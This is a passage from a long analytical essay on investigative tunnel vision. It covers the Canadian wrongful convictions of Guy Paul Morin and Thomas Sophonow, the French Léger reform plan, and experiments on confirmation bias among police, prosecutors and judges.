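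Both judgments concerned the review of detention, which the Léger plan gave to a judge, and neither barred prosecutors from directing investigations. That distinction mattered less politically, because the government was proposing to give the most sensitive cases to prosecutors just after the European Court of Human Rights had found them insufficiently independent, and it was offering no reform of their status.

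The plan never came to a vote. Magistrates and lawyers opposed the draft that Alliot-Marie circulated in March 2010. In July the Conseil constitutionnel held the police custody rules unconstitutional and gave parliament a year to replace them, so custody reform took priority. Alliot-Marie left the ministry in November, and her successor shelved the larger reform before the 2012 presidential election.

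Outreau gives only limited support to the Léger plan. The plan would have put Lesigne in charge of the investigation, and he shared Burgaud's theory. The defence could have taken its first request for an inquiry to someone other than the investigator. That would have been an improvement, because Burgaud and Lacombe ruled on requests that questioned their own investigation. But the defence could already appeal to the investigating chamber, whose overworked judges supported the investigators.

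The investigating judge survived mainly because the minister cannot tell an investigating judge what to do, a reason unrelated to Outreau. That independence protects the public when suspects are powerful, but in Outreau, where the suspects were poor, it also protected Burgaud from correction. Opponents of the plan could object that investigations would pass to prosecutors, who answer to the minister, without having to show that one judge working alone finds the truth more reliably.

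A law of July 2013 banned ministers from giving prosecutors instructions in individual cases. This removed part of the objection, but the government still appoints prosecutors. Prosecutors already handle the great majority of cases without an investigating judge, and without the supervising judge that Léger's committee had wanted.

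## Canadian wrongful convictions: tunnel vision in an adversarial system

Canadian defence lawyers, unlike those at Outreau, can look for evidence without asking a judge. If opposing lawyers were enough to prevent tunnel vision, serious cases should be rare in Canada. Wolson and London (2004), who were counsel to one of the Canadian inquiries, write that judges, lawyers and police took pride in a system they thought almost infallible, until DNA tests began to clear people it had convicted.

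### Guy Paul Morin

Nine-year-old Christine Jessop disappeared from her home in the small town of Queensville, Ontario, on 3 October 1984. On 31 December, walkers found her body 56 kilometres away. Someone had stabbed her, and there was semen on her underwear. The *Executive Summary* (1998) of the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin sets out the findings of Fred Kaufman, a retired judge who examined the case. Suspicion of Morin, the family's 25-year-old next-door neighbour, began in February 1985, when the girl's mother and brother told two detectives that he was a "weird-type guy" who played the clarinet.

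The detectives interviewed Morin eight days later and secretly taped him, but the recording stopped after 45 minutes because they didn't know they had to turn the tape over. They said he made several odd remarks, including that the body had been found across the Ravenshoe Road, a name that local people used but the detectives had never heard.

Morin's time card showed he left work at 3.32. The drive took 42 minutes, so he could not have been home before 4.14. The girl's mother and brother had told police they came home at 4.10 and she was already gone, which would have cleared him. But the family's dentist said they had left his office, 14 minutes away, at 4.20. The detectives spent two and a half hours with the mother and brother, told them their times were wrong, and suggested that the kitchen clock was slow, though the detectives did not believe this themselves. The mother later testified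 that she had thrown the faulty clock away, although a television re-enactment showed it still on the wall. Kaufman accepted that the detectives may have been right about the time. But the family's evidence could no longer confirm it after that interview, because the later time had come from the police.

The forensic evidence made Morin the prime suspect. A hair on the girl's necklace looked similar to his under a microscope, but so did hairs from two of her classmates. The laboratory also examined many thousands of fibres and found several from his car and home that resembled fibres from where the body lay. If each of 10,000 fibres had a one-in-2,000 chance of such a resemblance by coincidence, the laboratory would expect five matches even if Morin had never touched the girl. Stray fibres had also contaminated the samples in the laboratory. Two analysts knew this before the first trial and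 kept it from the police, the prosecution and the defence. The Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin was the first to reveal it.

Two jail inmates, both desperate to get out, claimed that Morin had confessed to one of them while the other listened. The prosecution also had an FBI psychological profile of the killer that did not closely resemble Morin, and police published a version edited to fit him. One detective admitted that if the profile had pointed to a woman, "probably we would have looked in the other direction".

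A jury acquitted Morin in 1986. Canadian prosecutors can appeal against acquittals, and they won a second trial, at which another jury convicted him in 1992. By then there were new witnesses. A policeman said that his dog had detected the girl's scent in Morin's car. Another remembered Morin staring straight ahead while the officer asked Morin's mother about the missing child. The girl's mother now said she had recognised Morin's voice screaming for help on the night of the funeral. Nobody had written any of this down at the time. Kaufman thought that group meetings and leading questions had made many witnesses' accounts stronger, and that some had strengthened their accounts in response to closer questioning. Adversarial challenge had worked for Morin at the first trial, but the prosecution had probably also learned from it which gaps to fill.

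Morin's lawyers attacked almost every prosecution witness at the second trial, so fiercely that Morin thought the jurors came to dislike his lead counsel and, through him, Morin himself. Their experts disputed the fibre similarities. A colleague of the laboratory's analysts, who watched the defence experts testify, later told the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin that he probably should have warned the prosecutors that the findings meant nothing even if the similarities were real. The defence asked to see the whole police file, but the judge refused. The lawyers could not expose the contamination through cross-examination because they had never heard of it.

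At the first trial, Morin's lawyers called psychiatric evidence that, if he had killed the girl, he would have been insane at the time. The prosecutors took this as confirmation of their belief that he was guilty, although the evidence only assumed that he had killed her and so could not make it more likely.

DNA from the semen cleared Morin in January 1995. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Morin Inquiry Report* quotes Kaufman as saying "we will never know" whether Morin would have been exonerated without it. The lead prosecutor at the second trial accepted the DNA result but told the inquiry he still believed Morin had confessed in jail. Kaufman called this tunnel vision "in the most staggering proportions". Innocence Canada's *Guy Paul Morin* reports that in October 2020 Toronto police used DNA to identify another man, Calvin Hoover.

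### Thomas Sophonow

On 23 December 1981, someone strangled Barbara Stoppel, aged 16, with a piece of twine in the Winnipeg doughnut shop where she worked. Manitoba Justice's *Thomas Sophonow Inquiry Report* (2001), by the retired Supreme Court judge Peter Cory, shows how the twine led police to the wrong man. A company in Washington State examined the twine and said it was its own. A second company, Berkley, which had a plant in Manitoba, thought the twine was not its own but offered to test it for a chemical tracer that it put in its products. The police never ordered the test, which would have cost 100 dollars.

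The police assumed that the twine came from the west coast, where a British Columbia power company used it, and looked for a suspect from that province. Thomas Sophonow lived in Vancouver, had visited Winnipeg that day and resembled the police sketch. The twine was Berkley's, but the police, like Wason's students, had not done the one test that could have proved them wrong.

In March 1982 two detectives questioned Sophonow for four hours and strip-searched him partway through for no good reason. Their notes differ on the wording of his most important statement, about whether he had stopped at the shop. Soon afterwards he showed an undercover officer in the cells the twisting motion the killer had used to lock the shop door. A prosecutor considered this the most devastating evidence in the case. The detectives denied having shown him the motion, but Cory concluded that they must have, because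 an innocent man had no other way to learn it. Sophonow could also have guessed it, since most door locks turn, so it was never strong evidence of guilt.

The eyewitnesses became more certain as the case went on. Police showed some of them a set of photographs in which only Sophonow's had a border and only his seemed to have been taken outdoors. One witness, Norman Janower, thought he knew the face but "couldn't be sure". He then tentatively picked Sophonow from a live line-up, and a sergeant told him he had chosen the police's suspect. Janower was certain from then on, even at the inquiry, after the police had declared Sophonow innocent.

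John Doerksen, who had chased the killer onto a bridge, did not recognise Sophonow at a line-up. Two days later, while carrying a newspaper with Sophonow's picture in it, Doerksen saw him in a cell. By the preliminary hearing, he was certain that Sophonow was the killer. Doerksen had already identified two other men as the killer. When police showed witnesses a fairer set of photographs, none of them picked anyone.

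Police had also interviewed Terry Arnold, who looked like the sketch, lived within five minutes of the shop and said he had once had a crush on the victim. His alibi had failed. Police had his fingerprints on file but did not compare them with the prints from the shop. A sergeant said Arnold had been overlooked, in an investigation that nobody was in charge of and in which groups of officers distrusted each other. Cory did not decide whether Arnold was the killer.

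Sophonow had an alibi too. Telephone records showed he was at a garage until 7.56 that evening, and the killer was in the shop by about 8.20. Police timed the drive at 14 minutes, so Sophonow could just have managed it. But the killer escaped on foot and police found no British Columbia car outside, so Sophonow would have had to park elsewhere and walk. The police never allowed for the walk. He said he had spent the evening taking Christmas stockings to children in hospitals. By the end of May a shop assistant had told police she remembered a man buying stockings for "kids in the hospital".

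The defence revealed Sophonow's alibi in stages because his first lawyer distrusted the police and wanted to know the prosecution's case first. Cory considered this proper, but police and prosecutors concluded that Sophonow was inventing the story as he went along. The adversarial system made good evidence look worse because it gave each side reason to withhold information from the other.

The twine evidence did more damage. On the night before the first trial, a prosecution witness told a junior prosecutor that a Manitoba company also made such twine. The prosecutor did not ask him about it in court, and the defence never learned of it. Sophonow's next lawyer assumed that someone had tested the twine and agreed to let the court read its west-coast origin into the record. Both sides therefore told the juries at the second and third trials that the twine came from the west coast, which was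 false.

The first jury could not agree, and the next two convicted. The Manitoba Court of Appeal overturned both convictions because the trial judges had not presented the defence's case fairly. Innocence Canada's *Thomas Sophonow* dates his final acquittal to December 1985. He had spent 45 months in custody, and for another fifteen years colleagues and neighbours took him for a murderer. The Winnipeg police reopened the case in 1998 and announced in June 2000 that he was innocent.

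The defence had some success at both first trials, where one jury acquitted and the other could not agree. But defence lawyers could attack only the evidence they knew about. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Stinchcombe* that prosecutors must give the defence all relevant material, whether or not it helps the prosecution. That rule would have covered the twine witness and Doerksen's earlier mistakes. It would have helped less with the fibres, because the laboratory had deceived the prosecutors too, and it could not have given the defence the result of a test that nobody had run.

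### The later inquiries

In a 2006 report, former chief justice Antonio Lamer examined three Newfoundland murder cases. According to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Tunnel Vision* (2011), the main investigator decided within 24 hours that Gregory Parsons had killed his mother, and police counted his demeanour against him. Lamer thought the prosecutors had adopted the police theory when they should have challenged it. In Randy Druken's case, the prosecutor called a jailhouse informer who had failed a lie-detector test. Passing such a test was not strong evidence of honesty either, since both informers in the Morin case had passed theirs.

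The inquiry into the conviction of James Driskell, who spent thirteen years in prison, concentrated on disclosure. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Canadian Commissions of Inquiry* describes serious institutional failures to give the defence information it was entitled to. Saskatchewan published its report on David Milgaard in 2008. Martin (2004), in *Lessons about Justice from the “Laboratory” of Wrongful Convictions*, attributes Milgaard's conviction to young informers whom police had pressured into false testimony.

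Stephen Goudge's inquiry, also of 2008, dealt with Charles Smith, an expert whom courts trusted too much. Smith was Ontario's leading pathologist for suspicious child deaths, although he had no formal training in forensic pathology. Outside experts reviewed 45 of his cases and disputed his opinion in 20. Unlike the Outreau suspects, the parents and carers he implicated were free to hire their own expert, but very few people had the necessary knowledge and many of the accused had little money. Without a rival expert, a defence lawyer would struggle to show that a confident one was wrong. Goudge wanted pathologists to disclose what the police had told them and which of that information they had relied on.

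### The recommendations and what became of them

In the Morin investigation, the detectives who developed the best suspect became the lead investigators, which gave them a personal stake in Morin's guilt. One of Kaufman's 119 recommendations was that police forces stop rewarding officers in this way.

In 2005 a working group of Canadian prosecutors drew up a shared list of recommendations on tunnel vision. The group advised that a prosecutor who had told police there were grounds for a charge should, where possible, leave the trial to a colleague. Second opinions should be available everywhere, and offices should welcome questions and consider the defence's point of view. Police and prosecutors should respect each other's independence and train regularly on tunnel vision. The 2011 report kept the list with small changes, including an explicit call for "contrarian thinking".

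There is good evidence that the services adopted much of this on paper. By 2011 every prosecution service had a policy on continuing critical assessment of cases, and the national police college gave future team commanders a full day of training on strategic decisions and tunnel vision. Most police forces used Major Case Management, which includes a devil's advocate. But a force can either give that role to one person or treat it as a mindset for the whole team, and only the first option requires a particular person to object.

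Evidence that the reforms prevented wrongful convictions is much harder to find. The prosecutors' reports list policies and courses, but do not compare results before and after them. Cory's main remedy for tunnel vision was a compulsory annual lecture, but by 2018 the Public Prosecution Service of Canada no longer believed that education alone could prevent it. The Service also observed that the prosecutors in the Morin, Sophonow, Milgaard and Driskell cases all had long trial experience, so the inexperience that people blamed in Burgaud's case does not explain these failures. Meanwhile, prosecutors had more evidence to read and stricter deadlines for bringing cases to trial.

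Cory had advised that if a test could trace the origin of material that supposedly linked a suspect to a crime, the prosecution must run it or lose the right to use the evidence. A later ruling is hard to reconcile with that advice. In *Fries* (2017), a murder appeal, the Manitoba Court of Appeal rejected a complaint that police had not tested every exhibit for DNA, partly because the defence could have asked for the tests. That is reasonable when the defence knows what exists and can pay for the work. In Sophonow's case, however, one defence lawyer did not know that a test was possible, and the next thought it had already been done.

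### Studying only known failures

The Canadian reports show that adversarial challenge can fail even when the defence is active. They cannot show how often it works, or whether it works better than the French system, because inquiries examine the cases of people now accepted to be innocent, and rarely cases in which a defence lawyer stopped a mistaken prosecution early.

Without a comparison to correct convictions, it is also hard to tell whether an early focus on one suspect is a sign of error. Suppose investigators settled early on one suspect in 95 of 100 wrongful convictions and in 80 of 100 correct ones. An early focus would then appear in nearly every inquiry report but be only about 1.2 times as common in wrongful convictions as in correct ones. To learn which features distinguish bad investigations, someone would have to draw closed cases at random and have reviewers assess them without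 knowing how they ended.

Known wrongful convictions are also an unrepresentative sample. Morin was exonerated because semen could still be tested eight years after the first attempt to convict him failed, and most crimes leave no comparable evidence. Martin suspects that less serious cases may be even more open to shortcuts and that some innocent people plead guilty, but almost nobody reinvestigates those cases.

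Hindsight is also a problem. Cory's inquiry started from Sophonow's innocence, and his finding about the door lock depends on it, but the detectives in 1982 did not know that Sophonow was innocent. Kaufman was aware of this problem and thought it unhelpful to decide years later which of Morin's remarks had deserved a follow-up. He also found that the prosecutors had been entitled to attack the alibi, given what they believed.

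Other findings do not depend on hindsight. A reviewer who thought Sophonow guilty could still have seen that his photograph stood out and that the twine needed testing. The laboratory would have been wrong to keep quiet about contamination even if Morin had been the killer. These findings are the most useful parts of the reports because a supervisor could look for the same faults in an open case.

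### A commission to review convictions

Cory also recommended an independent body, like Britain's, to review claims of wrongful conviction. At the time, a convicted person who had run out of appeals had to apply to the federal justice minister. Parliament created the Miscarriage of Justice Review Commission in December 2024, 23 years after Cory's report, through a law named after David Milgaard and his mother Joyce. The law leaves applications with the minister until the commission is ready to take them over.

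The commission will be able to investigate a claim itself and order a new trial or send the case to a court of appeal, but it cannot acquit anyone. It needs reasonable grounds to think that a miscarriage of justice *may* have occurred, whereas the minister had to find that one had *likely* occurred. The commission must also consider whether acting on the case is in the interests of justice. The lower threshold matters for someone like Sophonow, whose best evidence was a test that the police had never ordered, because such an applicant can't show that a miscarriage is likely until someone with the power to investigate has examined the case.

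## Experiments on how investigators and judges weigh evidence

The file of a wrongful conviction shows what investigators believed and how they interpreted the evidence, but not whether the belief caused them to interpret it that way, since the evidence might have looked strong to anyone. An experiment can test this by giving people the same case and varying only what they think of the suspect beforehand. By early 2020, psychologists had published about thirty papers, most of them experiments, on how people weigh the evidence in a criminal case as a whole. Just over half included police officers, judges or other professionals as participants.

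### The same evidence for and against a suspect

Ask and Granhag (2005), in *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, gave a homicide case to 50 Swedish criminal investigators and 68 students. Some participants first read that the suspect had a possible motive, and others that someone else might have committed the crime. Everyone then read the same evidence. Students who had read about another possible culprit found the evidence less incriminating than the other students did. The investigators found it incriminating whichever introduction they had read.

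Confirmation bias should favour whatever theory a person starts with, so the investigators' result looks more like a general tendency to presume guilt. But the experiment split only 50 people between two versions of a case, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

The experiment also measured need for closure, which is how much a person wants a firm answer rather than an open question. In a doctoral thesis on this and later experiments, Ask (2006) reports that investigators with a high need for closure were somewhat more likely to notice exonerating information when it supported their starting theory, and somewhat less likely when it contradicted that theory. The students showed no such pattern.

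In the thesis's second study, 49 investigators read about a witness who either supported or contradicted the main theory of a homicide. The witness's background and view of the scene were identical in both versions, but the investigators rated the contradicting statement as less reliable. In a later experiment, police recruits judged ten metres close enough to see what a person looked like when the evidence fitted their theory, but too far when it didn't. Their opinion of DNA evidence shifted less than their opinion of witnesses. Ask, Reinhard and colleagues (2011), in *Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence*, found a similar difference among law students while testing whether people discount contrary evidence to relieve the discomfort it causes.

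Some of this doubt is reasonable. Suppose an investigator thinks a suspect is 90 per cent likely to be guilty, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says it was someone else. The witness then has only a 31 per cent chance of being right, but the statement should still lower the probability of guilt from 90 to 69 per cent. The error is to stay at 90 per cent because the witness is probably wrong. Ask's investigators with a high need for closure came closer to that error, because the witness changed their view of the case less.

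### What people look for and what they ask

An investigator also decides what goes into the file. In *A Recipe for Bias*, O'Brien (2009) had 123 students work through a realistic police file on a shooting, which included ballistics reports and interviews with 22 witnesses. All the early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had fired. A shop clerk hesitantly identified him as a man who had bought cigarettes three blocks away, fifteen minutes before the shooting. Later evidence weakened the case against him. The shooting had probably happened an hour later than police first thought, the victim's nephew had a gambling problem and stood to inherit a fortune, and a man who did not fit Briggs's description tried to pawn items like those missing from the house.

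Some of the students expected other people to rate how persuasively they argued their conclusion. They read ambiguous facts as more damaging to Briggs, and proposed more inquiries about him, than students who had no such task. In a second experiment, with 96 people, the same pattern appeared on fewer measures. O'Brien concedes that the participants were not prosecutors, but they also had much less reason than a prosecutor to defend a theory. Although Burgaud, as an investigating judge, was not supposed to be an advocate, he had to justify each request for detention to another judge.

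Naming a suspect can have a similar effect. In related experiments, students who had to name one partway through a case file were afterwards more inclined to think that person guilty than students who did not. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about this research, reports that nearly everyone named the obvious suspect and tended to stay with him even after a stronger suspect appeared.

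In *Let's find the evidence* (Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers, 2010), law students read a case file and chose what the police should do next. Their preference for inquiries that might incriminate the suspect grew with the seriousness of the crime. That would be worrying for a case like Outreau, but O'Brien found no clear effect when she varied the seriousness of the crime in one of her own studies.

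Investigators' beliefs can even affect which physical evidence they collect, and later reviewers can't examine traces that nobody collected. *Justice at Risk?*, a 2025 study of bias in legal decisions, cites an experiment in which crime scene investigators made different judgments about securing traces depending on whether they had been told beforehand that the death was a suicide or a violent one.

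An investigator's belief can change the evidence an interrogation produces. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003), Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky paired 52 student interrogators with 52 suspects, some of whom had carried out a mock theft. The researchers led some interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty, and others that most were innocent. Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and more often judged the suspect guilty. They also pressed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent.

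Other people, who knew nothing of these expectations, then listened to recordings. They thought the suspects whose interrogators had expected guilt sounded more defensive and somewhat more guilty. If pressure makes innocent people defensive too, defensiveness has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the interrogator has removed nearly all its value as evidence. The suspects in the experiment did not face prison, and the interrogators were not police officers. The pressure can be much greater in real interrogations. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review research on the tactics that lead innocent people to confess.

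In a later test of a similar idea, *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin asked whether an arrest makes police officers presume guilt. Sixty Swedish officers with one to 39 years' experience as investigators read twelve ambiguous cases. In one, a woman said her partner had pushed her into a wall, but she had no marks from it, and he said she was taking revenge for an affair. In four cases, the officers decided for themselves whether to arrest the suspect. In four others they learned a colleague's decision, and in the last four a prosecutor's.

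The officers then wrote six questions for each suspect. Raters who did not know about the arrest decisions scored each question from 1 (assumes innocence) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (assumes guilt). For example, "Why did you point a gun at the plaintiff?" assumes guilt if the suspect denies doing so. Questions for arrested suspects averaged 5.23 and those for other suspects 4.42. The difference was less than one point, but the effect size, a correlation of 0.59, is large by the usual standards, partly because officers shifted so consistently. When officers chose questions from a prepared list instead, an arrest made no difference.

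The evidence from officers' own arrests is weaker, because officers may arrest people who already seem guilty to them. The researchers checked for such selection and found no sign of it. The other cases avoid the problem because the researchers fixed the decisions in advance, and the gap there was still about 0.7 points. Treating a colleague's arrest as a hint that the case is strong may be reasonable, but it can also spread an early mistake through a whole team.

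Officers also trusted suspects' answers less when they had arrested them (2.83 on a seven-point scale) than when they had left them free (3.66). An arrest made by someone else had no clear effect on trust, so the officers' distrust could have led to the arrests rather than resulted from them.

### Judges who order detention and then decide guilt

The same team ran a similar experiment with 64 Swedish judges, who each read eight scenarios. In some they decided whether to detain the defendant, and in others they learned of a colleague's decision. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and gave a verdict. Overall, they trusted detained defendants less. When they had ordered the detention themselves, they also rated the evidence as stronger and convicted more often than when a colleague had ordered it.

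Judges who ordered a defendant's detention may convict more often because they are reluctant to conclude that they jailed an innocent person. Selection could produce the same result, since judges who order detention may already find the evidence stronger. Suppose 100 judges read a borderline case. Fifty find it strong and order detention, and 40 of these later convict. The other 50 find it weak and leave the defendant free, and 10 of them convict. The conviction rate among judges who ordered detention is 80 per cent. If another 100 judges with the same range of opinions learn that a colleague ordered detention, and 50 of them convict, their rate is 50 per cent. The rates differ by 30 points even though ordering detention changed nobody's mind. A stronger test would have judges rate the evidence both before and after the detention decision.

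The experiment therefore modestly supports the French practice of having a different judge decide on detention. The separation achieved little at Outreau because the detention judges thought they could not discuss the facts with the suspects.

Prosecutors may change in a similar way once they charge a suspect. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, found that Swedish prosecutors were reasonably balanced before charging a suspect and while deciding whether to do so, but leaned towards confirming guilt afterwards. Law and psychology students who did the same task leaned towards confirming the guilt of arrested suspects throughout. The prosecutors' shift after charging supports the Canadian prosecutors' advice to hand a case over to a colleague at that point.

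### Coherence-based reasoning and order effects

In coherence-based reasoning, people's judgments of the evidence and the verdict influence each other. When people begin to favour guilt, for example, they re-rate each item of evidence to fit, which makes guilt seem more certain and leads them to re-rate the items again. By the end, nearly all the evidence seems to support the same verdict, and the decision feels easier than it was.

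As part of O'Brien's experiments, students said how far they agreed with fourteen general statements before they opened the file. One was that a person angry about being fired would probably cool off after about a month if he had found another job. Another was that a witness who picks someone out of a line-up within a few days has probably picked the right person. After reading the file, the students who were preparing to persuade others had moved towards opinions that made Briggs look guilty. This shift is hard to defend as learning from the file, because one shooting is almost no evidence of how quickly people in general get over losing a job.

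An investigator who re-rates each item of evidence in light of the others counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose three independent items each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they multiply the odds of guilt by 8, which turns odds of 1:10 into a probability of 44 per cent. If the investigator raises each ratio to 3 because the other two items make it seem stronger, the odds are multiplied by 27 instead, and the probability reaches 73 per cent without any new evidence.

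*Guilty until proven innocent*, a university news report from FIU, describes a study of experienced police officers by the psychologist Steve Charman. The officers first read incriminating, exonerating or neutral evidence and estimated the suspect's guilt. They then assessed four ambiguous pieces of evidence: an alibi, a composite sketch, a handwriting comparison and information from an informer. The more an officer believed in the suspect's guilt, the more incriminating these items seemed, an effect Charman called a "bias snowball".

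Officers who are suspicious of everyone would produce part of that link. But even officers who started with exonerating evidence thought guilt more likely at the end than at the start. Four ambiguous items should not have raised their estimates unless the items, on balance, pointed towards guilt.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues used a task closer to real analysis than the usual short puzzles. People's current belief changed how much weight they gave to evidence, but they still recognised which items supported the belief and which contradicted it. An investigator with this bias could still list the contrary evidence if a reviewer asked for it.

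The order in which people receive evidence affects their conclusions, although it should not. Likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/2, for example, multiply to 2 in either order. Police officers who read exonerating evidence before incriminating evidence were less convinced of guilt, which suggests that first impressions lasted. In some experiments with students, however, the last evidence counted most. Because these findings conflict, they don't support a simple rule such as always presenting the defence evidence first.

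The absence of evidence also tends to get too little weight. Students remembered the presence of fingerprints better than their absence and relied on it more, although a missing print can also be informative. At Outreau, the searches that found no camera or tapes were evidence against a network that supposedly filmed children, but they produced no physical exhibit.

### Do professionals do better?

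Experience does not reliably protect against bias. Lidén and colleagues' police study found no significant link between officers' years of service and how strongly their questions presumed guilt. In another experiment, crime analysts who knew the investigating team's theory were influenced by it whether they had worked for about seven months or seven years. The same could happen to any reviewer who reads the investigator's conclusion first, as the investigating chamber did at Douai.

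In one comparison, recruits were more suspicious than seasoned investigators. Decision logs from real investigations of serious crimes show that senior officers considered more explanations early on, and switched between them more, than inexperienced officers. Senior officers may also handle different cases, so the logs can't prove that experience caused the difference. Fahsing's *The Making of an Expert Detective* concludes that expertise may protect against biased decisions but that length of service alone does not predict good decisions.

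Police trainees showed the same bias towards guilt as Ask and Granhag's investigators. Trainees who initially suspected someone rated further incriminating evidence as more reliable than exonerating evidence, while those who initially thought the person innocent rated both kinds as equally reliable. Charman's officers also gradually moved towards believing in guilt after an exonerating start. If this pattern is general, an early favourable impression may protect an innocent suspect less than an unfavourable one would harm him.

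Officers under time pressure held more firmly to their first belief and responded less to new evidence. In another experiment, Ask made 61 investigators angry or sad before they judged a witness. The angry ones considered only the witness, while the sad ones also considered the conditions in which the witness had seen the event. The sad investigators were also more sensitive to whether the statement fitted the main theory of the case. Ask takes this sensitivity as a sign of careful thinking, but it could equally mean that the theory influenced how they judged the witness.

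An average effect size would not be meaningful because the studies measured different things, from trust in a denial to the choice of a police report, in samples that ranged from a dozen people to several hundred. Only two of the studies with professionals took place in the United States. Almost all used written cases that participants could finish in one sitting.

Real investigative failures are hard to reproduce on paper. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, used the case of Kees B, whom a Dutch court wrongly convicted of killing a child in a park in Schiedam. In a pilot study, 36 people read the evidence that had first made him a suspect, including his confession, and rated his guilt at 51 out of 100 on average. They gave an unknown person 41, but the group was too small to be sure the difference was real. Lenz and colleagues note that several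 earlier studies could not properly test a remedy for bias because their participants had not become biased. A short text can't recreate the months of pressure and publicity that the police in Schiedam faced.

### The case for narrowing early

No police force can investigate every possible suspect and follow every lead, so focusing on the most likely person is often sensible. Rossmo (2021), in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, observes that most investigations are short and quickly identify the offender. In major cases, many tips arrive before detectives have interviewed the witnesses or received the laboratory results. Following all of them can do harm. In one real investigation, a public appeal produced so many false leads that it delayed the inquiry. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein, whom O'Brien cites, argue more generally that mental shortcuts often work well and save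 effort.

Sceptics also say that people diagnose tunnel vision only after an investigation has failed. When the suspect turns out to be guilty, the same early focus looks like good detective work. Ask tested a related effect with police line-ups. Students who learned that the witness had picked the suspect thought the line-up more suggestive than students who did not know the result. Police trainees who learned that the witness had *not* picked the suspect thought it less suggestive. Learning the outcome changed both groups' opinions of the same procedure, though each group showed only half of the expected pattern.

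Canadian courts have been wary of such hindsight. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada quotes a British Columbia ruling that "the police investigation is not on trial" and that courts should not pick over police strategy afterwards. The judge asked whether gaps in the investigation left a reasonable doubt. That makes sense for deciding a verdict, but it does not show whether the police investigated well.

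The sceptics' argument explains some of the experimental findings better than others. Efficiency can explain why a detective checks the likeliest suspect first, but not why he would judge ten metres close enough for a witness who incriminates the suspect and too far for one who clears him. Another way to distinguish efficiency from bias is to look at how much an investigator's belief changes in response to strong contrary evidence. An efficient investigator becomes less confident and widens the search, while a biased one finds a fault in the evidence and carries on as before.

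The experiments provide much less evidence on whether early narrowing is a bad policy overall. In one virtual crime scene exercise, students who settled early on a suspect were more likely to be wrong, but hasty students may also have been careless in other ways. In many of the case files, including O'Brien's, later evidence casts doubt on the first suspect, so experiments using them measure the harm of narrowing when it is wrong but not its benefit when it is right.

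Suppose detectives who narrow early solve 95 per cent of cases when the first suspect is guilty and 40 per cent when the first suspect is innocent, while detectives who keep searching widely solve 85 and 70 per cent. If the first suspect is guilty in nine cases out of ten, narrowing early solves 89.5 per cent of all cases and searching widely solves 83.5 per cent. If the first suspect is guilty in only seven cases out of ten, searching widely does slightly better, solving 80.5 per cent against 78.5 per cent.

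Even in the first situation, early narrowing fails in three more cases per hundred in which the first suspect is innocent, and some of those failures could end in a wrongful conviction. Whether six more solved crimes justify that risk is a moral question, but research could estimate the numbers. An experimenter could randomly assign detectives to commit to a suspect early or late, on cases where the first suspect is sometimes guilty and sometimes not, and record their accuracy and the work they did. Researchers could also make a rougher check on real cases by reading police decision logs, provided they did not know the outcomes.

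## Experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a judge who gathers the facts alone will tend to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar", a phrase Damaska quotes in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). The judge needs some idea of what happened to ask useful questions, so an early guess has to guide the inquiry. That guess then becomes a conclusion, because facts that agree with it make a strong impression and the rest get less attention. Fuller's remedy was to have two opposing lawyers argue for different readings of the case, which gives the judge a reason to wait before deciding.

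Damaska, a law professor who knew both systems, accepted much of the diagnosis. Continental trial judges do most of the questioning, so they read the case file beforehand. He thought the theories they form while reading affect what they ask and which answers convince them. An investigating judge runs a greater risk, because he also decides what goes into the file.

Other defenders of the adversarial system claimed that partisan lawyers would also find more of the relevant facts than neutral lawyers would. Fuller could be right even if that claim was wrong, since a judge can keep an open mind about a poor collection of facts.

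### One speaker or two

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind of the University of North Carolina tested whether hearing two opposed speakers makes a biased judge rely less on his expectations. College students decided whether a man had acted lawfully when he used force against an attacker in a tavern. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. Some students heard one person present all fifty, while others heard a "prosecutor" present the damaging statements and a "defence" lawyer present the favourable ones.

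According to Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* (1977), the experimenters created the bias by first reading half of the students a series of cases, in most of which the conduct in question was unlawful.

Among students who had not heard these cases, the number of speakers made no significant difference to the verdicts. Biased students found the man guilty significantly more often when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging facts. That fits Fuller's argument, because a student who has just listened to a prosecutor knows the other side has yet to speak.

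Diamond and Zeisel suggest a different reason. Listeners may discount what a partisan tells them and be less critical of someone who seems balanced. If so, a one-sided file is most dangerous when it comes from an official with a duty to be impartial, as Burgaud's did.

The experiment could not show which arrangement produced better verdicts, because a case with 25 facts on each side has no correct verdict. Damaska pointed out that the students who followed their bias might have been correct. An arrangement that makes people more reluctant to convict will reduce wrongful convictions, but it may also increase wrongful acquittals.

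Damaska's main objection was that the laboratory "inquisitor" resembled no real continental judge. A continental judge questions witnesses and tries to reconstruct the whole story. The students in both groups just listened and had to take every statement as true, so they had no evidence to test. Damaska thought the procedure was closer to closing speeches than to the presentation of evidence, and continental courts also let both sides make closing speeches. He conceded the narrower point that, in a close case, a summing-up by two people counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a summing-up by one.

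Diamond and Zeisel likewise thought that some of the laboratory procedures were "only parodies of the real world". They wrote that in European courts the prosecution and defence do oppose each other, and that lawyers suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished.

The artificial design could have favoured either system. The laboratory inquisitor couldn't ask questions to clear up a doubt, which is the great advantage of an active judge. But he also couldn't neglect a lead or press a witness towards his own theory, which were the main dangers at Outreau.

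### Who searches harder

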